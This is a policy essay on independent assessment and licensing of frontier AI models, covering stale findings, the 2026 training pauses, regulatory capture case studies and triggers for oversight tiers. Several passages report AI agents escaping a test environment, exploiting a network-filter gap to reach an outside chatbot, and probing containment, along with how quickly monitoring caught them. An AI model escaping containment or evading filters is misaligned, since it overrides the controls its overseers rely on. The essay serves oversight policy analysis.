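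The trend may overstate how fast AI is changing in general. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

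A horizon ten times as long does not make a model ten times as dangerous. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius always represents the same change in temperature.

More importantly, the calculation describes the frontier, not the model under review. That model's weights stay the same while assessors test them, so a correct finding about them remains correct when a better model appears. For example, the existence of Claude Mythos Preview did not make METR's May review of Anthropic's risk report less accurate, but the review could not show whether Mythos was safe.

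Findings on a fixed model can go out of date for reasons that the trend doesn't measure. The developer can change the model's tools and filters, and users may find a way around its refusals or write software that makes the same weights more capable. A longer review gives testers more chance to discover such workarounds and software improvements before the public does.

Internal reviews go out of date as fast as outside ones. OpenAI took almost four weeks from its first warning about Astra to the release. The pace of progress is therefore a good argument against relying on one-off reports, whoever writes them.

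### Ways to keep up

Much of an assessor's work doesn't require a finished model. Before training starts, outsiders can examine the developer's tests, security and rules for stopping. At release, they need to check only that staff followed the procedures and that the results fell within agreed limits. This leaves less work to do at release, but a lighter final check may miss a danger the procedures don't cover. In 2017, the FDA began a similar pilot with nine makers of health software, including Apple and Fitbit. It planned to vet a company's development practices and then review its products more lightly. The FDA ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that such a system would need new legislation.

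Assessors can also test checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer send an auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights. Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed period, initially 10 days and possibly rising to 90, while training continued. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already doing damage. But further training may change the model's behaviour after a checkpoint is tested, and a short wait may miss problems that appear only in long tasks or among many agents.

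Conditional approval lets a limited group use a model while longer tests continue. People benefit sooner and their use provides evidence, but some face the risk before the evidence is complete. Withdrawing a product can also be slow. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on the condition that its maker run another trial. The trial failed in 2019, yet the drug kept its approval until 2023. A conditional approval for AI should therefore lapse on a fixed date unless the developer has produced the evidence. Conditional approval is unsuitable for open-weight models because nobody can withdraw them.

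An assessor can also make a finding expire when the system changes. The report would list the weights, tools, permissions and filters it covers, and would lapse if the developer changed any of them materially. This stops a company from citing an old report to support a new system, but a company that updates its model every week could need new findings constantly. If the developer decides which changes are material, it also has a reason to call large changes small, as it does under the EU code's exemption for similar models.

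Continuous monitoring can catch changes that nobody announced. Under the rules OpenAI introduced in August, if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false, the company halts the process that triggered it. eWeek reports that OpenAI expects the monitoring to add about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. An outside assessor could receive the same alerts, or test the monitors as Rein and Kaufman did.

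Monitoring detects a problem only after it has begun. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent used a gap in a network filter to reach an outside chatbot. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. That is quick, but an agent can take many actions in 18 minutes, some of them irreversible.

#### Change plans for medical software

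Some medical software uses machine learning, and its makers want to retrain it without applying for permission each time. Since a change in the law in December 2022, they have been able to submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA along with the product. The FDA's guidance calls for three parts:

- a description of the changes the maker intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing it and releasing the update, with pass marks set in advance
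- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol. Suppose a program checks brain scans for signs of stroke. The plan might let the maker retrain it on images from a new type of scanner, as long as the program still detects at least 95% of strokes in a separate set of test images. Using the program to look for tumours would need a new application.

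A similar plan for a frontier model could let the developer retrain its classifiers as long as they still blocked a set share of dangerous requests in the assessor's private test. A large new run of reinforcement learning would fall outside the plan. The regulator would not examine each update and would have to trust the developer to run the protocol honestly. The method also works only for foreseeable, measurable changes, so it would suit routine updates to safeguards much better than a jump in capability, when outside assessment matters most.

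### The delays of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in 2026. The companies chose these delays themselves, but a compulsory outside review could hold up the same kind of work, so the delays give some idea of how disruptive such a review might be.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. eWeek reported that the company did not say when the run would resume. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that an unreleased model had escaped its test environment and that OpenAI moved resources towards safety. The company tightened its test environments, network access and permissions. It still released Astra 16 days after the announcement, so the pause did not delay a major product launch for long.

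The August measures did not prevent the escape on 20 September, although OpenAI considered that incident less serious. On 25 September it announced that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and the pause lasted until 1 October. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI abandoned the training run involved and planned to start a new one with more work on alignment, while ChatGPT and the public API kept running. OpenAI is known to have lost at least six days of training and evaluation, plus one training run whose price it hasn't published. In return, it got stronger containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes OpenAI's offline environment for training and evaluation, which the company's strongest models attacked to find ways out. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects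 to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge.

Anthropic's delay was longer and did not follow a particular incident. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the first and usually the largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects.

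Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will make little difference to the pace of AI. Using its model, the group estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that this estimate is probably slightly too low.

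Amodei and Lifland are measuring different delays, since a product can arrive six weeks late even if research falls only a few days behind. Anthropic also gets six weeks to improve its security before it has a more valuable model to protect, which is useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

Restricting how a company uses its newest model would slow research more. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the automation of AI research, would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, and would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in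 *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. They explain that research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable.

All these figures come from the AI Futures Project's model, so Gould and Bostock's result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's. They are also medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers during 2027, a forecast they moved forward after METR's October assessment of Anthropic. If automation affects research less than they think, a wait would probably delay progress less.

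A compulsory wait would also leave time for outside assessment. An AAL-1 audit that took six weeks would fit inside a 60-day wait, so it would not delay the model's use in research any further.

### One company or all of them

A delay harms a company more if its rivals aren't delayed too. Suppose an American company is two months ahead of an American rival and nine months ahead of a Chinese one, and a review delays its work by six weeks.

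| | Only this company waits | All American companies wait |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over the American rival | Under three weeks | Two months |
| Lead over the Chinese rival | About seven and a half months | About seven and a half months |
| Cost to users | Small, if the rival's model is about as good | Six weeks without the next American models |

Waiting therefore hurts a company most when its rivals don't wait, while users lose most if every company does. Waiting alone also does less for safety, because a rival may release an equally dangerous model in the meantime. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development.

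Investors did not seem to punish Anthropic for waiting alone. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, citing Reuters, that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. But one morning's share price is weak evidence, and the same essay proposed rules that would also slow Anthropic's competitors.

An American review requirement would remove much of the disadvantage a reviewed company has against its American rivals, but it would not bind Chinese companies. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it wanted to keep its lead over China, Condon reports. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's answer is that America has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years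 of slower development, much longer than America's lead, and so would probably require an international agreement.

Outside assessment needs much less time than the American lead in AI, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A year-long licensing process could use up the whole lead, but a 30-day review would use only a month. These delays need not add up across models if the developer can train the next model while assessors examine the last. If each generation had to wait for approval of the one before, four generations would lose four months.

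## Conflicts of interest and regulatory capture

An assessor with the skill, access and time to find a fault may still play it down because a client, a future employer or a politician wants a favorable report. Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees, or another interest group, instead of the public.

### What capture is and how it comes about

The idea of regulatory capture owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if they served two or more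 and so competed with the railways. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to use it to keep rivals out.

Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. According to a retrospective in ProMarket, Stigler overclaimed by saying that regulation serves the industry "as a rule". The economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of capture, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition nearly every regulator is captured a little, so a narrower one is more useful here.

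Capture is an outcome. Four conditions make it more likely, though an honest assessor can work under any of them:

| Condition | How it can bend a judgment | Rungs most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by the assessed firm | The assessor fears losing the contract | Third-party audit |
| Revolving door | The assessor wants a job at the firm, or still holds its shares | Third-party audit, licensing |
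| Dependence on the firm for information | The assessor sees what the firm chooses to provide, and may adopt its view of the problem | Third-party audit, licensing |
| Political pressure | Politicians reward or punish officials for their findings | Licensing |

Financial dependence is most extreme in internal review, even when reviewers have veto power, because the company pays their whole salary. Different threats to independence need different remedies. Paying auditors from a central fund doesn't protect a public official from pressure by a president, and a rule against taking industry jobs doesn't help a regulator who has to ask the industry how its products work.

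### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how auditors are paid comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the plant chose and paid. As safeguards, the state certified audit teams, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

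Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 of these, chosen at random, under new rules for two years, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

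- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work
- engineering colleges took their own measurements to check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning
- in the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but 59% of the independent readings exceeded it. Auditors' figures clustered just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

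Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants they had not chosen, which is good evidence that the incentives made the difference.

The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. (J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the overall fall as 28%.) The 0.21 figure is affected by a few extremely dirty plants, and drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. Those plants had the most reason to cut pollution, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more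 than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was only slightly above.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the reform contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not vary it at random. They estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300, and call both figures tentative. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015.

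#### What transfers to AI

The finding about payment probably applies to AI too, since an evaluator that wants repeat business has the same reason to please its client as an auditor in Surat. The pressure may be greater in AI because there are so few clients. If an auditor worked only for the six companies in the White House accord and earned equal fees from them, each would provide 17% of its fees, which is above the limit of 10% or 15% common in other fields. With only three equal clients, each would provide a third.

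Re-checking is harder to transfer to AI audits. A second evaluator can rerun a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, just as a second laboratory can measure the same chemical in the same pipe. But much of an AI audit consists of judgments, such as whether a safety case is convincing. Two honest auditors may disagree about those, and a bonus for accuracy only works if there is a true answer to compare their findings with.

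Random assignment worked in a market with 42 audit firms in the first year. With three or four qualified AI auditors, a random draw would offer little choice, and each auditor would need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work. They add that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but that recent American experience suggests concern for reputation isn't enough without a regulator.

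The plants cleaned up because the state could close them. Most AI assessors report to a company's board or to the public, so even a truthful report may change the developer's behaviour less than a report to a state with that power would.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The regulator in Gujarat could at least have sent its own inspectors, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, had come to rely on the manufacturer's staff for much of the inspection itself. It let Boeing set up a unit of 1,500 employees who performed most of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. According to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, the FAA office that oversaw them had 47 staff, 25 of them engineers and technical project managers, or one such specialist for every 60 employees in the Boeing unit.

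The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. In October 2018, a faulty reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. An FAA report on the problem was still in management review the following March, when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way and killed 157. The FAA considered the report "overtaken by events" and never finalised it.

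A House committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). It also found "inherent conflicts of interest", Business Jet Traveler reports. In one case, an employee authorised to act for the FAA raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design.

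This was formally the top rung of the ladder, because no MAX could carry passengers without a public authority's approval, but much of the evidence for that approval came from Boeing's internal reviewers, and Boeing wanted the plane in service. The FAA depended on Boeing for information, and Boeing paid the people who supplied it, so two of the four conditions reinforced each other.

Reform of the FAA's delegation programme has been slow. Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of undue pressure on its delegated staff, and a 2020 law allows larger penalties (Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*). In 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the programme still did not prevent delegated staff from having conflicting duties (AINonline's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing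 Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021)). In October 2024, nine months after a panel blew off a new MAX in flight, the inspector general reported that the FAA had not shown how it would resolve allegations of undue pressure (Anchorage Daily News' *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024)).

Delegation can work. The same inspector general credited the FAA with an "admirable safety record" over decades in which it delegated a great deal. Delegation may work well for familiar designs, where the regulator knows what to expect, and badly for a new feature that only the manufacturer understands. Frontier models are more like the new feature. A licensing authority for AI could let developers run many of the tests, but it would need enough specialists of its own to choose the tests and repeat some of them. It would also need to give developers' staff a direct and protected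 way to contact it.

### Financial auditing after Enron

Financial auditing, unlike aircraft certification, used outside firms, but it also failed. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it, so challenging Enron's accounts would have put both fees at risk. Enron had hidden debts and inflated its profits, and it collapsed in December 2001.

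Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors and barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to another partner after five years. If a member of the audit team takes a top financial post at the client within a year of working on the audit, the firm can't audit that client. Independent directors choose the auditor, but the company still pays for the audit. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

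Audits seem to have improved, though it's hard to say by how much. The economists Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices reacted more strongly to surprising profit figures once PCAOB inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those whose governments blocked inspections. The auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The comparison is useful because the other parts of the 2002 reform applied to both groups.

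Audits still have considerable faults. In 46% of the audits that PCAOB staff examined in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Conflicts of interest have also affected the inspections. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, which let KPMG staff revise the files beforehand. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in staff exams.

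Reporting improved in both Gujarat and the United States after they introduced independent re-checking of audits, though only Gujarat changed who paid the auditor. I would therefore prioritize re-checking if AI policy could adopt only one of these reforms. The KPMG case shows why the choice of which audits to re-check should be kept secret.

### Who pays and chooses AI's assessors

AI developers usually choose their own assessors. OpenAI picked the four organisations in its November pilots. Anthropic selects its external reviewers, although its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the White House accord names no auditors. Each company can therefore hire whichever it likes.

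*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) warns that developers who choose their own auditors can "opinion-shop" for a lenient one. They can also influence the whole field by deciding which auditors get privileged access, since an evaluator that has never seen inside a frontier company will struggle to become an expert. An evaluator that takes no money from developers may still depend on their goodwill for its next project.

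Evaluators get funding from several kinds of sources. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists the funders of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes frontier AI auditing, including foundations, investors, the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former employees of frontier AI companies (but no executives). No donor provides a majority of its funding. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered free use of their models. AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

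These interests matter because Miles Brundage, AVERI's co-founder, also led the paper that proposed the AI Assurance Levels. The AI Underwriting Company, one of AVERI's funders, appears to be the AIUC that Desai describes as offering a certification for AI agents alongside a standard security audit. If so, it would profit from wider demand for assurance. Brundage also thinks requiring government approval before deployment will "rarely if ever" be right for AI, a view that favours auditors over licensing authorities. None of this makes the proposal wrong, and AVERI disclosed the funding itself.

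Audit firms have a more direct interest. Schellman's chief executive has asked for rules, and so has a commentary linked to the audit firm A-LIGN. The commentary, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut. The argument is self-interested, but careful auditors were undercut in Gujarat, where audits sold for less than the cost of the measurements. One test of an audit seller's motives is whether it would support rules that might reduce its business, such as letting a public body choose the auditor.

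#### Pressure on the government's testers

State assessors avoid the problem of fees but answer to politicians. The US government's testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the centre still had no permanent head in November.

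In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior officials from the agency would move to the White House. A White House official gave coordination problems as a reason. Supporters say that being closer to the president could bring the agency more attention and money. It would benefit from more money, since its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

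Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. No evidence has emerged that it has done so, but outsiders would struggle to notice because the centre has stopped publishing its test results. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped.

### The remedies

Under pooled funding, an assessor's income does not depend on satisfying the company it assesses. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that leading companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund, or about $10–50 million per company at 2025 spending levels. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Even $10 million would cover an AAL-3 audit at several million dollars a year.

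The plan has two weaknesses. It bases the levy on capital spending, but a developer that rents its computing power may have little capital spending while its cloud provider has a great deal. A levy based on total spending on computing would be fairer. Koivula and Tlaie would also have the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry group, start the fund. If contributions are voluntary, companies can threaten to stop paying, and the fund could become as dependent on them as the assessors are now. A compulsory levy would avoid this but would need a law.

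**Random assignment** of auditors stops developers from shopping for a favourable opinion, but it suits AI poorly until there are more auditors. For now, a regulator or the fund could choose the auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours this approach for AI, together with an oversight board that could discipline auditors and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. Developers will sometimes have a good reason to object to an auditor, such as poor security or work for a rival, so they could be allowed to reject one candidate for stated reasons, but not to pick the replacement.

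**Cooling-off periods** address the revolving door, which is a serious problem in AI because so many of the people who can assess a frontier model have worked for a developer or could. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some can't sell their shares in a former employer for some time after leaving. Making assessors wait a year before joining a company they have assessed would weaken the temptation to be lenient, but it would also make the job less attractive in a field that already struggles to recruit. Paying people during the wait would help, although no assessing organization can match what Meta has offered. Bans should be narrower for people moving from a developer to an assessing organization, so that an engineer who has just left Google could assess Anthropic but not Google.

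Rotation is supposed to stop assessors growing too close to a client. Gujarat already limited environmental auditors to three years with a client when Duflo and colleagues found widespread false reporting, so rotation isn't enough on its own. An auditor who must give up one client still wants a reputation for leniency to help win the next. In a market of three or four auditors, they would also soon return to their former clients. Replacing a third of the team each year would bring in new people without losing everything the team had learned.

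Using several assessors at once makes collusion harder. *Both eyes open* (2023) argues that even a powerful company would find it difficult to win over most of a large and varied group of private regulators, though it does not claim to have solved the problem. If each of three auditors has a 30% chance of softening a finding and they decide independently, the chance that all three do so is under 3% (0.3³). But if one company pays all three and can drop any of them, their decisions won't be independent, and the chance could be close to 30%. Adding assessors therefore works best once a fund pays them instead of the company.

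**Publication rights** help with all four conditions because they let other people compare an assessor's findings with what later happened. They are most valuable against political pressure, for which the other remedies do little. A law could require the government's testing centre to publish its findings by a fixed date, with dangerous details removed, so that withholding them would break the law. Publication can also push a regulator to act. The Indian state of Maharashtra publishes star ratings of factories' emissions, and J-PAL reports that in a pilot, rated plants seemed more likely to receive a legally actionable notice. However, publication rights help little if assessors are afraid to use them.

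### Licensing and large incumbents

Capture can also happen while a law is being written. Stigler's theory predicts that established AI companies will welcome licensing if it keeps out competitors, even if they act in good faith. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's observation that safety rules can help the public and still favour large firms. Big companies can afford to prove that a drug is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can. After the American banking reforms of 2010, many smaller banks left the market.

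Licensing would burden small AI developers more than large ones. If an application cost $10 million, it would add 0.5% to the cost of a $2 billion model and 10% to the cost of a $100 million one. A long wait would also hurt a start-up with one product more than Google, which has other income. If fewer developers remained, prices would be higher and the authority would depend more on each of them for information, which makes capture more likely.

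The usual reply is that a threshold can exempt small developers. Most start-ups would fall below the spending and revenue thresholds in ARI's blueprint and Anthropic's framework. Companies above them already need enormous sums for chips and staff, so the licence would be a small part of the barrier to new rivals.

I find this reply convincing for today's start-ups, but it will become less so as training becomes more efficient, because a company will be able to build a dangerous model while spending too little to reach such a threshold. A threshold based on capability would cover that company but also impose the full cost on it. The fund for assessments could pay for small developers' applications, which would keep the safety requirement and remove much of the barrier.

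Large firms don't always win in politics, either. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler concluded that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Companies that don't exist yet have the least influence, so whoever sets the thresholds should expect nobody to lobby on their behalf.

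A licensing authority would face pressure from other groups as well as developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, health workers and many other professionals, who might press a central regulator to hold it back. It adds that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulations instead of seeking new barriers. Both groups would have less to gain from lobbying if the law let the authority refuse a licence only because of specific catastrophic risks. The authority could not refuse a model because it might put lawyers out of work, but it would refuse one that helped novices make a pathogen, however much the developer had invested.

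## Where each level of independence should begin

Each level of independence needs a rule for when it begins to apply to a developer. If that rule depends on the capability tier, and the developer measures the tier, the developer also decides how independently others will check it. Anthropic's compulsory outside review has this problem because it applies only after the company concludes that a model has passed its threshold for automated research.

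A developer can stay at a lower level of independence without lying, by choosing which test result to rely on. Suppose a model is close to a threshold, and any one honest test has a 70% chance of placing it above the threshold and a 30% chance of placing it below. If the developer runs three versions of the test and relies on the lowest result, the chance of a result below the threshold rises from 30% to 66% (1 − 0.7³), assuming the results are uncorrelated. Staff can usually find a defensible technical reason to prefer one version of a test to another.

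*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) calls the choice of levels an important political question that governments have so far left to the companies. Anthropic's own policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves.

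### Who should decide the tier

The most direct remedy is for an outside assessor to repeat the developer's main tests, or run private ones, and then confirm or change the tier. METR did part of this when it read Anthropic's August risk report and judged that the models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy in November, two weeks after METR published its estimate of how fast the company was improving its models, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The timing doesn't prove that METR's work was the reason.

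Confirmation has to cover the lowest tier too, because the most worrying mistake is a developer classing a dangerous model as harmless. Some outside testing therefore has to begin before the level called third-party audit. This testing can be narrow, because an assessor who only has to determine the model's tier can skip the company's governance and security. A few weeks may be enough.

Someone other than the developer should choose this assessor. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department but let developers pay them, provided the payment does not depend on the results. Evaluators could still favor a developer in the hope of being hired again.

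Another remedy is to presume that a model belongs to the higher tier until the developer shows otherwise. The EU's AI Act does this for systemic risk by presuming that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on its own initiative.

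A presumption is useful when test results are no longer clear. Anthropic, quoted in The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the company's automated tests of research ability that they no longer helped to rule out the next level. A staff survey was also inconclusive, with estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranging from 30% to 700%. Anthropic chose to prepare a report on sabotage risk, as its policy required for the higher level. It was right to do so, but under a voluntary policy another developer could have treated the same uncertainty as a reason to stay at the lower level.

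The presumption works badly if no developer can ever rebut it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) argues that test scores once put an upper bound on what a model could do but were failing to by early 2026. Caputo and colleagues add that capability tests only ever set a lower bound, since a model may be able to do more than testers have gotten it to do. If every new model falls into the top tier by default, assessors can no longer use the tiers to decide where to spend their time.

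The third remedy is a trigger the developer does not control, such as the size of the training run. This avoids arguments about test results, but it measures something other than danger. The three remedies work better together. A simple trigger can bring a developer into the system, the presumption can determine what happens while the evidence is unclear, and an outside assessor can then decide the tier.

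### Possible triggers

A good trigger has to work even when companies try to get round it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set out criteria for the related problem of defining the work that a limit on AI progress should cover. Their definition should still work if companies relabel what they do, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. Westover and Sheffield would also rather include some harmless work than miss work that matters. That preference makes sense for a trigger that leads only to a short outside test, but much less for one that leads to a licence requirement.

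#### Training compute

Governments like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate the size of a training run before it starts. The EU uses 10²⁵ operations and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶. The Californian count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and most of the law's duties apply only to companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

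Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 challenge the higher figure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, states that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

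"Most" allows for exceptions, and a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, could be among them. One training run above 10²⁶ operations is enough to make a company a "frontier developer" in California. The threshold may therefore still identify the right companies while missing many of the models that matter, which is a good reason to attach duties to the developer rather than to each model.

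The line will also miss more over time, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in:

t = ln 10 / ln g years

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the improvement at about sixfold a year, which gives 15 months. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses a slower rate of doubling every 16 months, which gives almost four and a half years. At the faster rate, a law that takes a year and a half to pass and come into force would already be out of date by a factor of more than ten.

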